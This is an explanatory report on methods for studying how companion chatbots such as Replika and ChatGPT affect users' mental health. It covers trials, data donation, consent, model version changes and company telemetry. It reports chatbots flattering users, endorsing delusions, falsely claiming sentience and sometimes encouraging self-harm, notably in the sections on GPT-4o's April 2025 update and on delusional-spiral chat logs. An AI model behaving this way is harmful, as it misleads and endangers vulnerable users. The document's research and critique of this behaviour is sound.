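A randomised trial can do more to separate cause from effect, and outsiders can run one on a commercial chatbot. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recruited 183 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of two daily tasks. One group chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, using the public app or website. The other played word games such as Wordle.

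The researchers could not see anyone's Replika account, so they had participants take time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session and upload them every week. One of the researchers checked them all. This was laborious, but it worked. People in both groups did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 85% finished the trial, a much higher rate than in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The basic payment was $110 per person, or about $17,000 for the 155 who finished, which a modest research grant could cover.

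Loneliness, social health and relationships did not differ significantly between the groups. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company after one and two weeks, but the difference was gone by the end of the study. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike believed it had done more for their relationships, but they did not score higher on a separate scale of social health, so the benefit may have been mainly perceived.

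With about 78 people in each group, the formula from the previous section gives a smallest detectable difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The participants were also willing to be assigned a companion chatbot, and such people may react differently from those who seek one out. But researchers can use this design to answer a question that they can't answer with surveys, and a larger team could repeat the trial with several hundred people. The main thing the researchers could not control was Replika, which its maker can alter at any time. Only researchers who run their own chatbot avoid this problem.

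### Reading what people post in public

Researchers can also study people who never agreed to take part. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, the study of Reddit posts introduced earlier, began with 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on a Replika forum. The researchers collected everything these people posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared on such a forum.

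The study compared Replika users with three other groups: people who posted on forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI at all. It matched people on their earlier activity and language, then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. In an invented example, the share of posts expressing loneliness rises from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the matched group. The estimated effect is one percentage point, because the other point of the rise would probably have happened without Replika.

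This design covers two years and many more people than the trial. Its serious weakness is that the researchers know only when someone first posted on a Replika forum, and that person may have been using Replika for months by then. Joining the forum also changes what people write, since it gives them a place to discuss loneliness with others who understand. The study's rise in lonely language could therefore come from Replika, from the forum or from whatever led people to both.

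The researchers' ethics committee reviewed the project. The researchers replaced usernames with codes and paraphrased the posts they quoted, so that a web search would be less likely to identify who wrote them. These precautions are reasonable for public posts, but they would not justify collecting private chats without the users' permission, because people tell chatbots things they would not post on Reddit.

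### Reports from people who say they were harmed

The methods so far are poor at finding severe but uncommon harm. Another approach is to invite people who believe a chatbot has harmed them to report it. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, put a form on its website for these people and their families and friends. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of the reports, 95 from the affected person and 90 from someone who knew them.

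Clinicians working in pairs judged that 102 of the 185 reports described delusional beliefs. Fifty of these also described the chatbot endorsing the beliefs. More than half of all the reports mentioned social isolation, about a third a relationship breakdown and about a sixth the loss of a job. Four of the second-hand reports described a death by suicide. The raters agreed only moderately on which reports showed delusions, which isn't surprising because many reports are short and the raters couldn't examine the people described.

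These accounts are alarming, but they don't show how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many affected people did not fill in the form. The 185 reports would represent 1,850 cases if one affected person in ten reported, and 185,000 if one in a thousand did. People with delusions may not recognise them as delusions, and news coverage may lead others to blame a chatbot for an illness that had another cause. The researchers describe their work as early detection of a possible danger, and say it is not evidence of prevalence or cause.

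Two of the researchers have had OpenAI funding for other mental health research, and another is the chief executive of the Human Line Project, a support group. They declare both ties and report that OpenAI had no role in this study. The funding might tempt researchers to understate harm, and the tie to a support group might tempt them to overstate it, but both matter less than how the researchers obtained the reports.

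For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained chatbot conversations from 19 people, totaling 391,562 messages. Some of these people answered a public call for volunteers, others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had a language model identify them in the logs.

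They judged that about a fifth of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. In 69 messages, users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. Conversations tended to continue for more than twice as long after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's flattery may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have prompted more flattery.

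Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the 19 cannot show that chatbots usually make people delusional. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If those users' chatbots flattered them just as much, flattery alone could not explain why others lost touch with reality. The logs are most useful for showing, turn by turn, what goes wrong in a bad case, which no questionnaire can do. Developers can build tests from them, and researchers can check whether the same patterns appear in ordinary users' chats.

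### Complete histories and public collections

The donors in Zhang and colleagues' study chose which conversations to share. A complete history would be better, and the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), makes one easier to get. Article 15 gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. In *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation*, Boeschoten, Ausloos and colleagues (2020) proposed that researchers ask people to obtain these copies and donate them.

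*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 ChatGPT users this way. The files contain both sides of each conversation, the times and the model used, which is most of the information about exposure that an outcome study needs. The conversations date back as far as December 2022, and most took place long before anyone asked for them, so people cannot have been performing for a researcher in those. The researchers also recruited their donors through Prolific, and paid them $5 for their conversations and a few dollars more for a survey and other files. Almost half of the donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally does not protect them, so the method also relies on OpenAI offering an export to users outside Europe.

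The histories show that the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions about where to go next rose over time from about 11% to almost 50%. But the accompanying survey asked people how and why they used chatbots, not how they were doing. Researchers can collect three years of chat history after the fact, but they have to measure loneliness at the time. They could do both by recruiting people now, questioning them every few months and collecting their complete chat histories at the end. I know of no technical obstacle to this.

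Public collections of conversations are much larger, but they are less useful for studying people. The best known, WildChat, comes from a chatbot that researchers built on OpenAI's models and offered free to users who agreed to have their conversations shared. Karnam and colleagues examined a version with 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. Nearly 95% of the users had only one conversation, and just 837 had at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, the standard Karnam and colleagues set for their own donors.

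WildChat's users knew that others would read their chats, so they may have held back their most private concerns. The service also differs from the ChatGPT app. ShareGPT, another collection, consists of conversations that users chose to share, so it probably favours funny and impressive ones. Both are good sources for studying how people phrase requests or how models respond, but neither includes the measure of wellbeing that an outcome study needs.

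Even when donated conversations come with measures of mental health, many may be unusable. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reused 553 conversations that Replika and Character.AI users had donated to the earlier project by Hwang and colleagues. It excluded those that were too short or were roleplay unconnected with the user's own life, which left 145.

### What consent has to cover

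An ethics committee, called an institutional review board at American universities, normally has to approve a study on people before it begins. The committee considers whether the risks are justified and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to. Their understanding is hard to judge when a study uses chat logs, because few people remember everything they have told a chatbot over three years.

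Participants who agree to share their data must first export it. ChatGPT has a way to do this, but *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* needed a custom Chrome extension for Character.AI. According to the supplement to the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the extension ran entirely on the participant's computer and let people review the file and delete sensitive parts before submitting it. This gives people control over what they share, but they may delete the parts that matter most to a study of distress. Some companies' terms also restrict tools that collect data from their sites.

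Participants also need to know where their chats will be sent. Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of messages, so they use language models to analyse them, and those models may belong to other companies. Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini to label their logs. Zhang and colleagues first summarised each session with a model on their own server, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the summaries. The second method reveals less to the outside company. A consent form should state plainly which method the researchers will use.

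Chats also contain information about people who never consented. Someone asking for advice about a marriage may describe a partner's drinking, a friend's affair and a child's diagnosis. Karnam and colleagues did not collect the file with each donor's name and contact details, but they acknowledge that the conversations could still identify people. The Human Line Project removed identifying details before Moore and colleagues received its logs. This protected users and the people around them but left the researchers without the donors' ages or other background. No method protects third parties completely, which is a good reason to keep raw chats secure and publish only paraphrases.

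Teenagers are harder to study. Zhang and colleagues, like the OpenAI and MIT team, studied only adults. Research rules in the United States generally require both a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, though committees can sometimes waive the parent's permission. A 15-year-old who has told a chatbot about an eating disorder or violence at home has good reason not to involve a parent. Studies that insist on parental permission will tend to miss the teenagers whose conversations are most worrying. Thirteen of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project concerned people under 18, which shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

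People who have died cannot consent to having their conversations studied. One of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, and family members supplied some of the study's logs. A bereaved family may want the conversations examined more than anyone else does, but an ethics committee also has to consider that the person who wrote them might have objected.

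Researchers who collect private chats should also expect to find people in danger. Zhang and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 18% of the conversations in which Character.AI users disclosed the most about themselves. Such a message may be months old when someone reads it, and the researchers may know the writer only by a Prolific ID. Automated screening helps, but it makes mistakes. Moore and colleagues checked the 81 messages that their software had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. They did not do the same check on the hundreds of thousands of messages that the software had not flagged.

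Whether researchers have a legal duty to act depends on the country and on their profession. Either way, before they receive any files, they need to decide who will review flagged messages, how soon, and what to do if someone seems to be at immediate risk. They should tell participants about this plan, since it may mean breaking a promise of anonymity. A team that will only read old logs should say so clearly, because donors might otherwise assume someone is watching over them.

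Finally, researchers must decide how donors can change their minds. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes a tool for donating WhatsApp messages that is a good model. Donors choose which group chats to share, and whether to share the past two months, the next two months or both. They learn how to stop the collection themselves, and it ends automatically after two months. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) reports a Swiss experiment in which some chatbot users could choose how much data to donate, for what purpose, where it would be stored and for how long.

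Withdrawal gets harder as a study goes on. Researchers can delete a file before they analyse it, but they can't remove one person from a published average, or find that person's chats once they have destroyed the link to a name. If they have released the data publicly, other people will already have copies. Karnam and colleagues promised not to share donors' chat histories with anyone and to delete them within three years of the project's end. The promise is sensible, but it means other researchers can't check the results against the original data.

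### Who declines

About four in five of the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey did not share their chats, even for $20. Those who did were more often single, had used Character.AI for longer, confided in it more and had lower wellbeing. The supplement's text describes them as more intensive users, but its table shows the opposite. The table is presumably right because it contains the estimates. The researchers again applied a Heckman correction, with the same limits as in the two-wave study.

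*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reviews research on data donation and notes that even people who say they are willing to donate often don't finish. People who trust researchers more are more likely to finish, and completion rates differ between platforms. In one study, TikTok users completed donations less often than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. A correction for missing participants that works for ChatGPT users may therefore fail for Replika users.

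The Character.AI users who donated their chats were, on average, less contented than those who declined, so a study of the donated chats alone would make the platform's users look unhappier than they are. Researchers can measure such differences only if they also question the people who decline, as Zhang and colleagues did.

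## ChatGPT's changing models and trials that hold the model fixed

A company can change its chatbot at any time while researchers are following its users for a year, which would be a problem even if every user shared their chats and nobody dropped out. The history of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, shows how much can change. Suppose a team had begun a year-long study of ChatGPT users on 1 March 2025.

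### A year with GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year. An update on 27 March would have changed the model less than a month into the imaginary team's study.

Another update went out on 24 and 25 April. OpenAI wrote in its *Model Release Notes* that subtle changes had made GPT-4o "more proactive and better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". In fact the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. A week later OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". A researcher who read the original note would have had no reason to suspect an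 important change that week.

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system instructions, the text a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got it back first and paying users later on 29 April. The sycophantic version was therefore live for about four days, with different instructions towards the end.

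On 7 August, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default. Some paying users objected, and on 12 August they got GPT-4o back as an option, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. Three days later the company made GPT-5 warmer. From then on, the team's paying participants could have been using either model, and those who returned to GPT-4o had often done so because they liked its warmth. Any comparison of loneliness between the two groups would therefore have been confounded.

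Researchers who knew which model a person had selected still could not be sure which one had replied. OpenAI was already sending sensitive parts of some conversations to other models. From 3 October, it sent conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a model that does not reason step by step before answering, such as GPT-4o. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore have received replies from GPT-5 Instant at the moments that matter most in a study of outcomes. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but a person in crisis is unlikely to ask.

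On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that means 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in September, it was still about 700,000 people. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* adds that old conversations continue on newer models, so a single logged conversation may begin with one model and end with another.

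By the end of February 2026, the imaginary team would have had a year of data on "ChatGPT", averaged over versions that most people could no longer use. The OpenAI and MIT trial will soon have the same problem. On 10 November 2026, OpenAI announced in the Filipino edition of its release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release*, that it would end Advanced Voice in ordinary voice conversations on 11 December.

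### What else changes under the same name

A chatbot's behavior can change without a new model. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI rewrote the system instructions of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. Since October 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to automatically choose which saved details about a user to prioritize, based partly on how recent they are and how often the user brings up the subject. Two people using the same model on the same day can therefore get quite different replies.

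Changes to safety rules matter especially to studies of emotional dependence. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how it intends its models to behave. The section discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the chatbot. A study of dependence that ran from September to December would have spanned this change, but researchers couldn't tell from the date of the amendment when the models began to follow it.

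The features and model people get also depend on their age and what they pay. Since 29 September 2025, parents with linked accounts have been able to turn off ChatGPT's memory or voice mode for a teenager and set hours when it is unavailable. When OpenAI released GPT-6 in October 2026, it gave most paying users GPT-6 Sol and everyone else GPT-6 Luna, so two participants who both report using GPT-6 may be using different models.

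On 10 January 2026, OpenAI accidentally shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its "Extended" setting. It restored the old setting and explained the mistake on 4 February, so even researchers who checked the release notes daily would have learned of the change 25 days late. Outside researchers have had similar trouble before, such as when Meta made emergency changes to its feeds during studies of the 2020 US election.

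### How a short-lived version disappears in an average

Let *d* be the effect that a version would have, in standard deviations, if people used it for the whole study. Let *f* be the share of the study for which it was live. If effects add up steadily over time and the other versions have no effect, the study will see about

*f* × *d*

The smaller an effect is, the more people a study needs, and the number rises with the square. Rearranging the formula for the smallest detectable difference, with the same 5% threshold and 80% power as before, gives the number of people needed in each group:

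*n* ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Replacing *d* with *f* × *d* multiplies this number by 1/*f*². Suppose a version would raise loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations over 12 weeks but is live for only three of them. Then *f* is 0.25 and the measured effect is 0.075. Detecting that effect takes about 2,790 people per group, 16 times the roughly 174 needed to detect 0.3.

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was live for about four days. If using it for a full year would have had an effect of 0.3, the imaginary team would have needed about 1.45 million people in each group to detect the effect of those four days.

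The same formula applies when only a share *f* of participants use a version, unless the researchers can identify those participants and analyze them separately.

The formula is only a guide, because effects may not simply add up. If a version's effect wears off, a final questionnaire won't detect it when the version was live early in the study and may overstate it when the version was live at the end. Effects can also cancel out. If one version makes people lonelier by 0.2 standard deviations over its half of the study and its successor makes them less lonely by the same amount, the final result will be zero, and readers may conclude the chatbot is harmless. Questioning people every week or two would reveal some of these patterns.

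For sudden events such as psychiatric emergencies, knowing the dates lets researchers count only those that occurred while the version was live and exclude the rest, which would add noise. As long as any harm shows up quickly, the study then needs only 1/*f* times as many people instead of 1/*f*² times. If the version was live for three weeks out of twelve (*f* = 1/4), the study needs four times as many people instead of sixteen.

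### A month with a model that could not change

Researchers who want a chatbot that stays the same can run an open-weight model. The developer of such a model has released its weights, the numbers that determine its responses, so anyone can keep an unchanged copy.

The largest trial of this kind is *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It studied how a chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour affects its users. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and controlled its behaviour by adding a steering vector, a set of numbers that changes the model's internal activity as it writes and pushes its replies towards a trait.

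They multiplied the vector by a number, λ, to set its strength. At λ = +1 the chatbot was at its warmest: it joked, displayed emotion and claimed to have lived through things. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had built it. Two intermediate settings brought the total to five versions. A steering vector is much harder for participants to override than written instructions to be warm, which they can sometimes talk a chatbot out of following.

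In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census, talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly chose which of the five versions each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later. In the main trial, 89% of participants finished, compared with 39% in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

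People who talked to the warm versions felt about 2.5 percentage points better right after a conversation than those who talked to the cold ones, but this difference shrank over the weeks. The novelty also wore off. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but the gap was 4 points by the twentieth, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging.

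The researchers measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing with validated questionnaires, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. After a month, the warm and cold groups did not differ detectably on either score. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations). This is much stronger evidence than the "no significant effects" of the OpenAI and MIT trial, which could have missed an average difference several times larger.

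Both groups used a chatbot, though, so the result shows only that a warm chatbot was no better or worse for them than a cold one. To find out whether using a chatbot at all made a difference, the researchers compared daily users with the people who had just one conversation. Those who discussed personal matters every day had about the same emotional health as those who did so once. Those who discussed politics every day seemed slightly better off, by 0.09 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that discussing politics with a chatbot helps, because the researchers did not assign people to the studies at random. The published confidence interval for the figure, 0.08 to 0.25, also isn't centred on it, so one of the numbers may be a misprint.

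The warm versions did increase attachment. People were sadder when the conversations ended, and more of them intended to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to leave it, which they interpret as an early sign of dependency. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a warm version instead of a cold one. This is worrying, but the pattern is a long way from addiction. It depends only on whether each person's liking and sadness trended up or down over four weeks, so small random changes could misclassify someone.

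### What a fixed model gains and loses

This design gives independent researchers nearly everything they lack when they study ChatGPT. They know which version of the model each person used, they can assign versions at random, and no company can withdraw one halfway through. Meta had no say in how the Oxford team used Llama. Another team could repeat the trial years from now with the same model and steering vector, but nobody outside OpenAI can bring back the version of GPT-4o from 26 April 2025.

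The main drawback is that the trial is less realistic than ordinary chatbot use. Llama-3.1-70B is far smaller than the leading commercial models, and the study paid participants to talk to it on a schedule, usually for less than ten minutes. People who spend three hours a night with a companion they have known for a year may react differently, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign someone to do that. The trial also cannot show how the current ChatGPT affects its users.

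A trial that holds the model fixed can show what a particular trait does, and traits persist from one version to the next. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 chatbot models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Warmth rose over the three years, and the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their own Llama model at λ = 0.28. Attachment in the trial was strongest at λ = 0.5, so commercial chatbots appeared to be moving towards the level at which people become most attached. This conclusion assumes that people respond to warmth in ChatGPT much as they do in Llama, which is plausible but untested. If they do, researchers could score each new commercial version within days and use the trial to estimate its effects, without running a new month-long study each time.

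A company can run the same sort of trial with its own models. For *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 992 people to discuss relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no background information about them. A second group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

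Participants' views of the chatbot changed over the five days, including how competent, useful and close to them it seemed, but personalisation explained less of this change than repeated use did. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and responded to advice. The finding about repeated use is weaker, because nobody went without a chatbot and people's answers may have changed simply because they filled in similar questionnaires every day. None of the study's five main questions was about wellbeing. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but ended up with about 330.

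Because the researchers controlled the model, they could fix a problem they found in their pilot study. The chatbot sometimes made emotional conversations more intense, so they rewrote its instructions for all three groups before the main trial began. OpenAI had to make a similar correction in April 2025, while hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT.

In the Oxford trial, too, access to earlier conversations had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Together, the two trials suggest that changing a chatbot's tone may matter more over a few weeks than changing its memory. Neither trial lasted long enough to test a chatbot that remembers years of someone's life.

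Most university teams can't build their own chatbot and keep it safe. *Cloze* (Flathers, Cipriani and Torous, 2026) describes an open-source platform, also called Cloze, meant to spare them the work. Researchers choose a model, write its instructions, assign participants to groups and schedule conversations. Cloze stores the model version, the instructions and the time with every message. Its rules for handling a crisis stay in place whatever else researchers change. It looks like an ordinary chatbot so that participants don't behave differently because the software is unfamiliar.

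Such records are needed. Flathers and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies of language models in mental health care in which only 57% documented even basic settings. Cloze is still at an early stage, and its main test so far is a study of cognitive skills training. Its records can be only as exact as the names that companies give their models. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI offered developers both dated models and one called "chatgpt-4o-latest", which changed whenever the company updated it. Cloze can also run open-weight models on a university's own computers, which is the only way to be sure that a model will stay the same and remain available.

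### Updates as natural experiments

Researchers can also use updates as natural experiments and analyse them with difference-in-differences, as in the Replika study on Reddit. They need to know when a change happened and who got it first, and they need measurements from before it. The order in which people got the change should also be unrelated to how they were already faring.

OpenAI's updates often meet some of these conditions. When the company withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, free users got the previous version back before paying users did. But the gap was less than a day, too short to affect anyone's loneliness.

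The rollout of age prediction left a longer gap between countries. In January 2026, ChatGPT began estimating which users were under 18, and Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, reported that the EU would follow in the coming weeks. Researchers already surveying teenagers in France and Britain, say, could have compared the two groups during those weeks.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice before it retired GPT-4o on 13 February. A team could have recruited people who relied on the model and questioned them before and after that date, but it would have needed a study already approved for an event of this kind, because 15 days is very little time to get approval from an ethics committee. People who were already using GPT-5.2 would have made a reasonable comparison group, since they lost nothing that day. The first answers would not have been a clean baseline, because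 some people were probably upset as soon as they read the announcement.

Companies can run much better experiments than these. Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which it gives the update to a small number of users and compares them with others. It looks at thumbs-up ratings, which replies people prefer and how they use the product. The sycophantic update did well in this test because people liked it. The Oxford trial suggests why such tests can mislead, since the warm versions' advantage over the cold ones was much larger in the first conversation than in the twentieth. If OpenAI kept two such groups on different versions for two months and sent both a loneliness questionnaire, it would have a randomised outcome study of the real product.

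### The staged release of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began to move users under 18 into a separate version of its chatbot. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), this version should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The change was large, public and gradual, so it looks at first like a good natural experiment for testing whether such rules protect teenagers.

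The first difficulty is timing. OpenAI expected to finish moving accounts within two weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. If it moved them at a steady rate, the earlier half had the new version for only about a week longer, on average, than the later half. If the change steadily reduced loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations over 12 weeks, one extra week would reduce it by 0.025, and detecting that difference would take about 25,000 teenagers in each group. Researchers would also need to know the day each account moved, which OpenAI has not published.

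Australia had to wait longer, with full availability expected on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). If all Australian teenagers waited until then, the gap was three weeks, and a study would need about 2,790 people per group, as in the earlier example. But many American pupils go back to school in late August, while Australian pupils are mid-term. The new version includes homework reminders and a study mode, so the school calendar could easily affect the results. And because only one country got the new version late, anything else that happened in Australia that month could be mistaken for an effect of ChatGPT.

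It is also hard to tell who got the new version. ChatGPT moves people to it if they give an age under 18 or if it predicts that they are under 18. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the topics people discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT among the signals for this prediction. Talking to ChatGPT about depression at three in the morning may therefore raise or lower a teenager's predicted age. If so, distress would affect who gets the protections, which would confound a natural experiment. The predictions can also change over time, and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes continuous refinement of the system.

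The rules on romance and dependence also arrived together with break reminders, the study features, warnings before uploading sensitive images and new alerts to parents about eating disorders. If teenagers became less lonely, nobody could tell which of these changes had helped. Many teenagers already had parental controls and some age-based protections, so the new version differed less from the old one than you might expect from the new name.

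Finally, researchers had no time to prepare. They would have needed to question teenagers before 18 August, the day of the announcement, often after getting their parents' permission. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) points out that OpenAI opened a grant programme on teenagers and AI on 8 September, the day the rollout was due to end. Anyone who received a grant would have missed the change.

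The release was therefore a poor natural experiment, but the age boundary it created may be a good one. When someone with a verified date of birth turns 18, ChatGPT moves the account to the adult version. Researchers could recruit 17-year-olds now and question them every two months. Those with a birthday in January would lose the teen protections about six months before those with a birthday in July, and people don't choose their birthdays. Turning 18 also changes other things, such as what a person may legally buy. To account for that, the researchers could also follow teenagers who don't use ChatGPT as they turn 18.

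Researchers wouldn't need OpenAI to tell them which version each participant had. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, people eligible for age prediction can see in their settings whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18. Participants could send a screenshot with each questionnaire, as the Replika users in Guingrich and Graziano's trial did. Some would have the wrong version for their age, which would make the measured effect smaller. If 60% of the 17-year-olds had the teen version and 10% still had it after their birthday, the groups would differ by only 50 percentage points. The measured effect would then be half its true size, and the study would need four times as many people.

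### What a sufficient version record would contain

A pharmacy records which product and strength each patient received. A chatbot company could do the equivalent by storing a short code with every message and changing the code whenever it alters the model, the system instructions or the safety settings. The record should also show the time, whether the chatbot used its memory, whether the user was in the adult or the teen version, and whether they were in an A/B test. If the user selected one model and another replied, the record should name both.

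If the file that users can already export included these codes, researchers could sort donated conversations by version. They would also need a public, dated list that explains each code in enough detail to distinguish a new image tool from a new personality. Companies could add to the list the share of users who had each version on each day, so that researchers could plan around gradual releases.

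No company appears to publish all this, though OpenAI provides part of it. The ChatGPT histories that Karnam and colleagues collected include the time and the model used, but the model is named GPT-4o on both 20 April and 26 April 2025, even though it behaved quite differently on those two days. Researchers can work out which version was in use on each of those days by matching the times to OpenAI's announcements. They can't do this for 24 or 28 April, when users were split between the two versions.

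OpenAI's announcements of model changes have improved. In August 2024, the company introduced an update to GPT-4o with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it did not know how to describe the differences in detail. After the sycophancy episode, it promised to announce even subtle updates, and it has since published notes on changes to tone, system instructions and thinking time. The notes still have gaps. The ChatGPT release notes go from 14 to 20 August 2026 with no entry for ChatGPT for Teens, and the *Model Release Notes* for 18 August cover only the related changes to the Model Spec.

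OpenAI must already know which model produced each reply, since it has to run that model and count the message against the user's limits. A code identifying the model would reveal nothing about how it works, so trade secrecy is a weak reason to leave the code out of the export.

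## What AI companies measure and fund themselves

AI companies already have their users' conversations, the times they took place and the model that wrote each reply, all of which outside researchers struggle to collect. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from company telemetry, the usage data that a company collects and analyses about its own users. OpenAI has also started paying outsiders to study how chatbots affect people.

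### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so the company did not know how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

By October 2025, OpenAI was measuring distress among ChatGPT users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users showing each of three kinds. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the smallest share comes to more than half a million people.

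| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Unlike the user figure, the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The three groups overlap, so adding up the last column would count some people more than once.

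These figures tend to lose their qualifications as people repeat them. OpenAI wrote of indicators of "potential" suicidal planning or intent, but in a journal article on testing chatbots, Bentley et al. (2026) write that roughly 1.2 million weekly users "indicate a suicide plan or intent".

OpenAI does not appear to have published newer percentages. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* reported 1.2 billion users in October. If the 0.15% still held, it would now be 1.8 million people. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially and that later ones might not be comparable.

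OpenAI has said more about how well ChatGPT replies. In October 2025 it reported that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance had improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These gains matter, but OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the models to meet them and ran the tests. Replies are also hard to judge. The clinicians OpenAI recruited for the 2025 work agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

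### How false positives can swamp a rare signal

Suppose that 0.06% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or 480,000 people, express suicidal plans or intent in a given week. Suppose also that a classifier catches 80% of them, or 384,000 people, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. That is an excellent error rate, but applied to almost 800 million people it produces about 800,000 false positives. The classifier would flag nearly 1.2 million people in total, or 0.15% of users, and about two-thirds of those flags would be wrong.

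Other invented numbers would also reproduce OpenAI's published share. If the classifier never flagged anyone wrongly but caught only 40% of real cases, the same 1.2 million flagged users would mean that 3 million people were at risk. Without knowing the error rates, a reader can't tell whether the true number is nearer half a million or 3 million.

In a footnote, OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and flagging more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for these false positives.

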